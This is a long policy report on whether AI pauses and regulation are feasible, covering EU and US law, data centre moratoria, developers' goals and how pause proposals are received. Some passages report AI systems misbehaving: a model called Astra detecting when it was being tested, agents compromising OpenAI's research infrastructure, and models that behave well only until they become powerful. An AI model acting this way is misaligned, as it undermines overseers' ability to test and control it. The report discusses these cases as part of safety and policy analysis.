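The European Union passed a much broader law, the AI Act, in 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and most of those duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. The European Commission said there would be no pause.

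The companies had a good argument. The act describes what a high-risk system must achieve in general terms, such as appropriate accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the details to technical standards. In 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed the deadline, and it soon became clear that many of the standards would not be ready until well into 2026. Companies would have had a few months at most to redesign their products to meet them.

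In November 2025 the Commission changed its mind and proposed postponing the duties to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. The European Parliament and the member states backed those dates in 2026.

Opponents were therefore right that the timetable was unworkable, but they hadn't shown that the duties were. A company could legally comply without the standards by producing its own evidence that its system met the act's requirements, but it would have borne the expense and the risk of guessing wrong. As with American cars, the rule was kept but its date was postponed. Waiting until the standards exist removes most of that expense and risk, provided the standards bodies finish them.

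The delay also had little to do with frontier AI. The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, though the code of practice explaining how to meet them had appeared only three weeks earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the act and created legal uncertainty. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess and reduce severe risks by methods they largely choose, so they didn't have to wait for a finished standard.

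### Fifty sets of rules

American companies also object to many different state laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a patchwork of rules could disrupt innovation at a critical time. Representative Erin Houchin, quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, says that the United States could fall behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The proposed remedy is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

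A patchwork of state laws is unworkable if one state requires what another forbids, but the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't conflict in this way. A developer that reports every serious incident within 24 hours meets both California's and New York's deadlines, and one that passes an Illinois audit breaks no law elsewhere. The laws also apply mainly to a handful of companies that have more than $500 million in revenue and can afford lawyers.

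Small companies have a stronger complaint, but mostly about laws other than those on frontier AI. States have legislated on hiring algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and much else. Frazier's examples in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026) include bills in Utah and Washington that would make AI companions remind users, sometimes as often as every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Frazier doubts that the reminders would work, and adds that startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them the burden of frontier laws.

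The main preemption proposal in the House doesn't match these complaints very well. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it would override state laws on how companies build AI but not those on how people use it. That would remove the few, fairly similar laws on frontier models and keep the larger and more varied set that affects ordinary businesses. One reason for this choice is that a company can change a product's settings from state to state, but it can't train a separate frontier model for each one. Conflicting state rules on training would therefore be a severe problem. So far such conflicts are only predicted, and Congress could deal with them by overriding only the state rules that conflict with federal law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill from March 2026 takes this approach, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

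The car industry also offers a precedent for state AI laws. The Clean Air Act stops states from setting their own emission standards but lets California apply for permission to set stricter ones, which other states may copy. Carmakers have therefore faced at most two sets of standards. Ruckelshaus used this arrangement to test catalytic converters in one large market, and a state AI law could test outside audits before Congress required them nationwide. Illinois is about to test such audits, unless Congress preempts its law first.

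### In Congress

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to reject a broad ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump directed officials by executive order to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the officials considered onerous. This effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

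The same month, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state rules for three years in return for federal rules that were stricter in some ways than any state's. Large developers would have to give licensed auditors full access to their records, staff and systems every six months, and could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. Other Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and safety groups also opposed it, because it would stop states from responding to new dangers while Congress did nothing.

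The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the act as an attempt to set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

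The midterm elections in November gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could still set stricter rules. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. This would satisfy most of the unions' and safety groups' objections but very few of the industry's, because state laws would still differ wherever a state chose stricter rules. Trump could also veto the bill.

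Amodei's June 2026 proposal for aviation-style testing would go further than either version, because it would let the government block a model's release or reverse it. A government agency could do the testing, or private evaluators could do it under government inspection. Amodei would also add protections against political favouritism. Without them, officials could use that power to punish a company they disliked.

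Certification works for aircraft partly because engineers know what a safe aircraft has to withstand. AI evaluators are in a worse position. When outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, they had no recognised standard for passing or failing it. Aviation rules ground any aircraft that nobody can certify. If regulators treated AI models the same way, mandatory testing could become a halt that nobody had voted for. If they let uncertain cases through, testing might change very little. Congress can decide who bears the burden of proof, but it has to write that decision into the law.

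The bill that Anthropic was privately circulating in Congress put the burden of proof on the government. Politico published the text on 16 October. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Developers could easily comply with such a rule, but the government would seldom be able to use it. With a model like Astra, officials would have to prove a danger that the testers could neither confirm nor rule out.

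### Stopping construction

Some politicians would restrict data centres instead of models. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public. Some local governments have already acted. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a planned data centre.

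A moratorium on building large data centres is about the easiest limit on AI to enforce. A large data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, and the officials who already control these can refuse them without learning anything about AI or deciding whether a model is dangerous.

Local moratoria on data centre construction mostly move it elsewhere, because a company turned away by one town can build in another. A national moratorium would do much more, but companies could still build abroad, fit existing sites with better chips, and improve their algorithms. It would also delay data centres used for harmless purposes. It would be a slow and imprecise way to pace frontier AI, though it might reduce the compute available to AI developers a few years later.

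The prospects of a national moratorium depend mainly on whether politicians want one. An NBC exit poll in November found that AI and data centres weighed heavily in how more than half of voters chose, though many of them may care more about electricity bills than about superintelligence. A moratorium would still need the signature of a president who rejects even a slowdown.

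## Do developers' own goals pass the same test?

AI developers have plans at least as ambitious as any treaty. They want to automate AI research, build superintelligence, keep it under control and use it to cure most diseases. Yet people usually expect only advocates of a pause to show that their plan is realistic before discussing whether it is good. Grace noticed this mismatch in 2022 and thought it was a mistake.

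### Two standards of ambition

Grace condensed years of conversations with AI safety researchers into a short comic dialogue. One group says that AI might kill everyone, so they should design a godlike, perfectly good AI to prevent that. Others reply that this sounds extremely ambitious. The group agrees, but says the problem is very important and they are extremely smart, so it might work. They spend 15 years on it and give up. When someone suggests trying to stop people from building the dangerous AI, they object that this would mean coordinating a lot of people. They say they may be arrogant enough to think they can build a machine that remakes the world as a paradise, "but we aren't delusional".

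She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but she thought the first guess should be "probably", and that people should think for a while before dismissing the idea. Her strongest claim was that it is wrong to hold technical safety work and coordination to such different standards. She said safety researchers made huge efforts to overcome huge technical obstacles, but treated the obstacles to coordination as reasons to drop the subject. She compared this to a friend who is invited to the beach and objects that a parcel is due, then that it is windy, then that a jacket needs washing. If Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, had taken the same attitude to technical work in 2005, she said, he would have given up.

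Grace also suspects that people treat any force, however small, as unlimited. They count a pause as no time if it can't last forever, and they call a regulation worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. She thinks even a couple of years' delay could matter a great deal, because safety research would continue and geopolitics and public opinion can change quickly.

She is less convincing when she argues that coordination can happen without any treaty. She points out that the whole world coordinates on barely eating sand because people know it isn't in their interest, and that good information about a sufficiently dangerous AI might have the same effect. But nobody gains by eating a little more sand, whereas a slightly better model is usually useful and sells well. Nobody knows in advance which improvement will be the dangerous one, either. A developer could therefore sincerely believe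 that superintelligence would be fatal and still see no reason to skip the next model.

### Why can't four company heads arrange a pause?

In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Grace turns from researchers to the people in charge. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, yet all four keep racing. She asks whether anyone thinks a mutual pause wouldn't happen if they talked and decided they wanted one. China's leader would have to agree too, but she asks whether the four really have no way to contact him and nothing he wants. She doesn't feel they are "bringing their A game to this", given that they are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances.

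Her post is almost all questions, but some of them have answers. American antitrust law is one obstacle. According to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, a company can pause by itself without much legal risk, because the relevant offence requires an agreement. If competitors formally agree to pause, a court might treat this as a plain restriction of output, which is illegal whatever the reasons. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor.

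The four also have less power than their titles suggest. Their investors expect growth, and their researchers can leave for a rival. OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Altman in November 2023, but the staff revolted and he was back within days. Staff might also revolt against a chief executive who announced a long pause. The four also don't run Meta, DeepSeek or Moonshot, so they couldn't pause development there.

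None of this makes a pause impossible. Congress can change antitrust law, and if a government imposed the same pause on every company, no chief executive would have to defend it to investors. But Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would be enough to get "a decent slow-down", while admitting that she had little evidence. Events since September 2026 have been an early test of that guess, which so far looks too optimistic. All four men now favour some kind of restraint, and their companies have delayed a few training runs by weeks, but the four have never jointly attempted the pause she asked about, and Amodei doesn't want one. Their record is evidence that changing leaders' minds about the danger isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether a joint attempt would succeed.

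### What developers said they would do

Developers' goals have deadlines and sums of money attached, so it is possible to check them.

| Goal | Announced | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the alignment of superintelligence (OpenAI) | July 2023 | July 2027 | Unsolved; OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 | Reached |
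| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Autumn 2025 | March 2028 | In progress |
| Stargate, $500 billion of American data centres (OpenAI and partners) | January 2025 | January 2029 | First large site finished, others under construction |
| Cures for most diseases (Amodei) | October 2024 | 5–10 years after "powerful AI" arrives | No approved drug that AI discovered |

OpenAI met its target for an AI research intern, which Altman had set during a livestream (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every day that its human researchers worked. But people had to step in at least once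 in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and people still did nearly all of the high-level planning. A full AI researcher is therefore a much bigger step, but OpenAI has 15 months left to build one.

Stargate had a messier history. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced it as a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it "immediately". A year later the company had hired no staff, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had argued over who was responsible for what, and lenders had refused to finance data centres that OpenAI wanted to build itself. OpenAI then made separate deals with Oracle, SoftBank and several cloud companies. In April 2026, it announced in *Building the compute infrastructure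 for the Intelligence Age* that it had already secured the 10 gigawatts it had planned to secure by 2029.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) points out that those gigawatts represent signed contracts, and most of the buildings didn't exist yet. The site in Abilene, Texas, was finished around the start of November. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that it holds the equivalent of about a million H100 chips and cost $31 billion. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected that the seven American sites would pass 9 gigawatts by 2029, though it warned about financing, equipment and local opposition. The original arrangement failed, but the goal survived, and nobody concluded from the joint venture's troubles that large data centres were infeasible. Advocates of a treaty could fairly ask for the same patience when a first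 round of talks collapses.

The medical forecast is harder to judge. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. He defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. If such a system arrived in 2026, the predicted progress would be complete between 2031 and 2036.

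IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) found that by October the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Transformer, a publication about AI, explains why even a very capable AI might be slow to produce new treatments. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same tumour cells evolve, and finding out whether a treatment keeps patients in remission for five years takes five years. Amodei's essay also discusses such limits, and he expects AI to find ways around many of them eventually. But in August he wrote that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises" to benefit the world (quoted in Willison 2026).

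In other areas AI has improved faster than most people expected. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, which had been open since 1859. Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems. The trend is similar in ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

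Musk's promises about self-driving cars are the best-known missed goals. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened on time. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, in a small number of cars with an employee in each.

These examples, though not a random sample, suggest that developers have done best where they could buy more chips and train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. They have been slower where they depended on roads, patients or regulators.

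### The goal that OpenAI stopped funding

The alignment goal is the most relevant to a pause, and it went worst. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It called this "an incredibly ambitious goal" and admitted that success wasn't guaranteed, but also described aligning superintelligence as a tractable machine learning problem.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of compute. AI systems would help people judge work too difficult for people to judge alone. Other tools would search the automated researcher for bad behaviour and suspicious patterns in its internal workings. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of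 the compute it had secured by then.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% in each. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said its research teams would take over the work (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). It still hopes that an automated AI researcher could do alignment research.

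This failure is weak evidence about whether alignment is possible, because OpenAI never made the effort it had announced. The plan failed for lack of will, which is the usual reason for calling a pause unrealistic. The commitment was also much easier to keep than a treaty, because a single company had made it voluntarily, it needed no rival's consent, and it covered only compute the company had already secured.

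### Where the comparison is unfair

Sceptics of restraint have good reasons to say that building AI and stopping it are different kinds of task. One is that only one developer has to succeed in building it. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 20% chance of building superintelligence in some period. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the same five each have an independent 90% chance of keeping to a pause, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Superintelligence is then more likely to be built than the pause is to hold, even though each developer would probably fail to build it and would probably keep to the pause.

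The second calculation is too pessimistic, because compliance isn't independent. Companies are more likely to keep a rule that their rivals are keeping, and inspectors can deter those tempted to break it. Building superintelligence also takes a lot of cooperation, and OpenAI says that no single company can build the infrastructure alone. But the basic asymmetry is real, because OpenAI can pay its suppliers and replace any that refuse, while nobody can replace China in a treaty.

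Builders also earn money from partial success, since a developer that aims for superintelligence and falls short can still sell the better model it made along the way. A negotiator who gets halfway to a treaty may have nothing. Grace can reply that partial restraint also has value, since a one-year slowdown is better than none if the extra time reduces the danger. But everyone shares the benefit of that year, while the company that waited bears most of the loss.

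Finally, engineers don't usually have an opponent, and researchers can repeat a failed experiment thousands of times. People who dislike a treaty can lobby against it, hire lawyers to look for loopholes, hide equipment or wait for the next election. On the other hand, the laws of physics are fixed, while governments can change their minds when they become frightened, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis.

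Some points also support Grace. A short pause that relied on inspectors and cameras would need no new science, and only a few firms would have to stop. She adds that obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work. Regulators who know little about AI could design a bad safety test, but they would probably still slow the field down.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that this last argument works for broad limits but not for narrow ones. After finding that Astra might be extremely dangerous in cyberattacks, the company restricted the model to more secure research environments. According to OpenAI, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. But its researchers moved most of the spare chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A clumsy rule may therefore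 barely slow a developer if it covers only one kind of model, but it would be harder to escape if it limited total computing power.

### Building it safely

For anyone who wants the technology to turn out well, the alternative to a pause is building superintelligence and keeping it under control. The sceptics compare a pause only with building it. Yet when Amodei argues against a pause, he says that developers can build AI safely, so the alternative he is defending includes keeping it under control.

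Once the goal includes safety, the sceptics' three advantages mostly disappear. If five developers all build superintelligence and each has a 90% chance of controlling it, the chance that all five do is again 59%. Partial success may be worth much less, because a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave could be as dangerous as one that never behaved well. Safety researchers may also face opposition from the AI systems themselves. About half the time, Astra detected that testers were examining it, and in July OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

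Developers could answer that only the first superintelligence has to be safe, because it could stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. This was also the plan in Grace's dialogue. But a race tends to reward the fastest developer rather than the most careful, and the winner would have power over everybody else.

One of Grace's models also casts doubt on the idea that a careful developer should try to win. She supposes that an unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing disaster, that a reckless rival is racing at full speed, and that the rival can use half of any safety work the careful developer does. The careful developer has a 50% chance of winning if it spends nothing on safety, and no chance if it spends everything. It still does best by spending everything on safety, because this gets the rival halfway to a safe design. She doubts that her models are very good, and different assumptions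 would change the answer. For example, the effect would disappear if the rival ignored the safety research.

The evidence for the two projects compares roughly as follows.

| | A verified pause of a year or two | Building superintelligence safely |
|---|---|---|
| What people already have | Inspectors, chip registers, cameras | Partial methods for today's models |
| What is missing | American and Chinese governments willing to try | A method that works on systems smarter than people |
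| Closest precedent | The Asilomar pause, the ABM Treaty | None |
| If it fails | The race resumes, perhaps with more distrust | Possibly human extinction |

Senior researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have said that important safety problems remain unsolved. Axios reports that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that the company wasn't clearly on track to find one. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. The same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI has also said that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, although it plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

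These statements don't show that the developers will fail. Hubinger's estimate is compatible with humanity probably surviving, and AI agents have already done useful alignment experiments on their own. Developers have also reached capability goals that many people thought were decades away, but that success is only weak evidence that they can control the models they build.

This report counts a goal as feasible if people would succeed if they seriously tried. By that definition, a short pause has a stronger claim to feasibility than safe superintelligence. The main obstacle to a pause is that the two governments don't want one, and the definition sets that aside by assuming they try. The main obstacle to safe superintelligence is that nobody knows how to build it, which would remain true however hard everyone tried. A long halt may be less feasible than safe superintelligence, because it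 would have to hold through decades of improving algorithms. Safe superintelligence may also be more likely to actually happen than a short pause, because companies are spending enormous sums on superintelligence while neither government is seeking a pause.

Sceptics have one more good reply, that a temporary pause doesn't replace the alignment problem. Someone still has to solve it before development resumes, so the advocates of a pause need both projects to succeed. This is true, but the developers need alignment to succeed as well, and a pause would give them longer to work on it. Let q be the chance that an attempt at a pause succeeds, g the amount by which a successful pause raises the chance of a safe outcome, and c the amount by which a failed attempt lowers it. Leaving aside the other costs of delay, the attempt is worth making if

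q × g > (1 − q) × c

Suppose an attempt to secure a pause has a 10% chance of success, and a pause would raise the chance of a safe outcome by 15 percentage points. The attempt is then worthwhile unless failure would lower that chance by more than about 1.7 points. A researcher can therefore work on alignment and consistently reject a pause only by arguing that the extra time would hardly help or that a failed attempt would do real damage. The fact that an attempt would probably fail isn't enough reason to reject it, and people trying to build a safe superintelligence without a plan already accept that in their own work.

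## Whose proposals are treated as serious, and why?

People judge whether a limit on AI is realistic partly by who proposes it. On 30 March 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute publicised its pause letter, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about the letter at a White House briefing. According to the transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Jean-Pierre responded by describing what the administration was already doing. Doocy then quoted an expert, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believed that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this didn't sound good. People laughed, including Jean-Pierre.

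Doocy's wording invited the laughter, and Jean-Pierre's first response was a remark about his delivery, so the laughter was not necessarily a judgment of Yudkowsky's proposal. She answered both questions by saying that the administration had a comprehensive process in place, so neither proposal received much consideration. The letter called for a six-month pause, while Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reports that Yudkowsky wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium.

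### Reviewing the book and its authors

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. They wanted a worldwide halt on severe terms. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in the libertarian magazine Reason, lists among their terms a limit of eight advanced chips for anyone without international monitoring, a criminal ban on some research, and strikes on rogue data centres.

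Some reviewers paid more attention to the authors than to the argument. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) accused Yudkowsky of mistaking an obsession with death for fear of a "techno-deity". A New York Times reviewer compared the book to a Scientology manual and complained that it didn't define superintelligence. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Zvi quotes a reply from Steven Adler, who found the definition on page 4.

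Sympathetic reviewers also criticised the book. Transformer's *Book Review* recommends the warning but calls the book a chore to read, and Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it less coherent than the authors' earlier work. Currier (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, quotes the Guardian's reviewer, who recalled that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but added that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

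Others concentrated on the claim itself. The Argument's reviewer, in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, thought the only question that mattered was whether the claim was correct. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, took it seriously enough to examine it for Lawfare's national security readers. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI would cause extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. His comment comes from the book's own website, so it isn't evidence of average opinion, but it does show that a person with a conventional military career could take a halt seriously in public.

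The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, called a moratorium unlikely because nobody would write off so much shareholder value. That prediction about motives doesn't show that a moratorium would fail if governments tried one.

### Similar proposals from other people

PauseAI, the campaign group that wants a treaty with China, is asking for something close to the verified pause that Anthropic described in June 2026 as a good option to have. PauseAI wants an actual pause and Anthropic wants only the option, but both would need much the same agreement. By November METR's evaluators were working inside Anthropic, but campaigners still had no such access. In *AI #195*, Zvi announced a protest at Anthropic for 19 November, the day the company first sold shares to the public.

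When Amodei and the other company heads backed a slowdown in September, the BBC's technology editor described "a chorus of serious voices", according to The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*. Amodei's position as a company head got him taken seriously, but the same article says that many people saw his proposals as unrealistic.

In November Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, went further than the company heads. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. This is fairly close to what Yudkowsky wanted in 2023. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described Christiano's warnings as part of a general rise in alarm, but noted that he was speaking for himself and that most of the field still expected the extreme dangers to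 be years away.

Politicians have used insiders' warnings to support demands that the insiders didn't make. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that people could lose control of superintelligence. Wang asked the industry to change course but did not ask for a pause. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, and asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn Congress.

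| Who | Proposal | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Six-month pause | White House pointed to existing work; no leading lab announced a pause |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Indefinite worldwide moratorium | Laughter, then the same official answer |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Worldwide halt with strict chip limits | Bestseller; reviews from admiring to contemptuous |
| AI company employees, July 2026 | Tools for a future slowdown | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
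| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower progress, within the American lead | Rival company heads agreed; Trump refused |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Pause until alignment and security improve | Press reported it as a sign of alarm among experts |

The proposals that the companies supported were also the mildest, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of who made a proposal from the effect of what it asked for. Christiano is the most useful case because he was an insider making the kind of demand associated with outsiders. He got a respectful hearing, but no government had adopted his proposal by early December.

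### What insiders know

One good reason to listen to insiders is that they can see what the companies are building. After four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence because it could have helped competitors. Outsiders could not have produced this estimate and can't properly check it.

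Anyone who relies on insiders has to trust people with a stake in the answer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes this point about policymakers, who recognise their own ignorance and turn for help to dominant companies with interests of their own.

Insiders also disagree with one another. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that Amodei repeated his call for slower development at a San Francisco conference where the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, argued against slowing down. "Run as fast as you can," the Nvidia executive said.

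Insiders' expertise also covers only part of the question. Someone who trains models may know better than anyone how soon they will become dangerous, but has no special knowledge of whether the Chinese government would accept inspectors. When Amodei said in January that a slowdown was untenable, he was largely making a claim about governments. A diplomat would have been a better authority on that, so audiences that defer to Amodei about the danger have no reason to defer to him equally about feasibility.

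### Money and access

Money may also influence which proposals officials consider. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry's influence produces policy that serves the industry at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for it in American AI policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think tank experts and others in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

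| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and remedies officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, dinners) | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The prestige of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

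Agenda-setting is most directly relevant to feasibility, because people stop discussing what they consider infeasible. One interviewee said companies regularly told policymakers that the United States had to avoid regulation to win an AI arms race with China. Another described executives who dismissed outside experts as outdated and promoted the "builders", who supposedly weren't worried because they understood AI. By 2026 many builders were worried, and some opponents of a slowdown began to question their motives instead.

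Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the danger that critics of Amodei's plan usually mention. Most did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. Seventeen interviews can show that informed people see these channels in use, but not how much each channel changes policy. The list may also have prompted some of the answers.

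Wei and colleagues also cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms, often accompanied by claims that regulation stifles innovation or harms the national interest. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* adds that some officials owned shares in companies they regulated. But these instances don't show how often companies tried to influence policy and failed.

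Groups other than companies also have interests to protect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies would all try to sway a central AI regulator. Campaign money has also gone to both sides. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

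In September 2026, the heads of some of the world's most valuable private companies asked for restraint, and President Trump turned them down within three days. Money and access probably helped them get a hearing, but wealth was not enough to get them what they asked for. Other wealthy people wanted the opposite, and so did Trump.

### Presenting a slowdown as national security

Amodei presented his plan as compatible with American power, since it protected the US lead over China. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that two days before his essay, Anthropic accused people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using 151 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities. This framing probably made the plan easier to discuss in Washington, because a politician who dislikes treaties can support tighter chip controls and action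 against copying.

The national security case for guardrails didn't persuade Trump, who called the demand for them a "SICK conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Two years earlier, Wei and colleagues had found that companies used rivalry with China to argue against regulation. Both sides can appeal to national security, so that framing alone can't explain which side prevails.

Warning of imminent, world-changing AI may even backfire. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that such warnings helped convince the American government that it had to have the technology. He cites the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who dropped Anthropic for OpenAI after Amodei refused to let the military use his company's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Hegseth might have wanted the technology anyway, but a warning that AI could decide who dominates the world also gives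 anyone who wants to dominate it a reason to seek AI.

### Moderation and what it leaves out

Advocates of restraint disagree about how much to ask for. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes two groups. One stays moderate to keep the trust of academia, industry and government. The other, around Yudkowsky's institute, thinks the public is tired of cautious language. Both groups believe what they say, and each thinks its own approach is better public relations.

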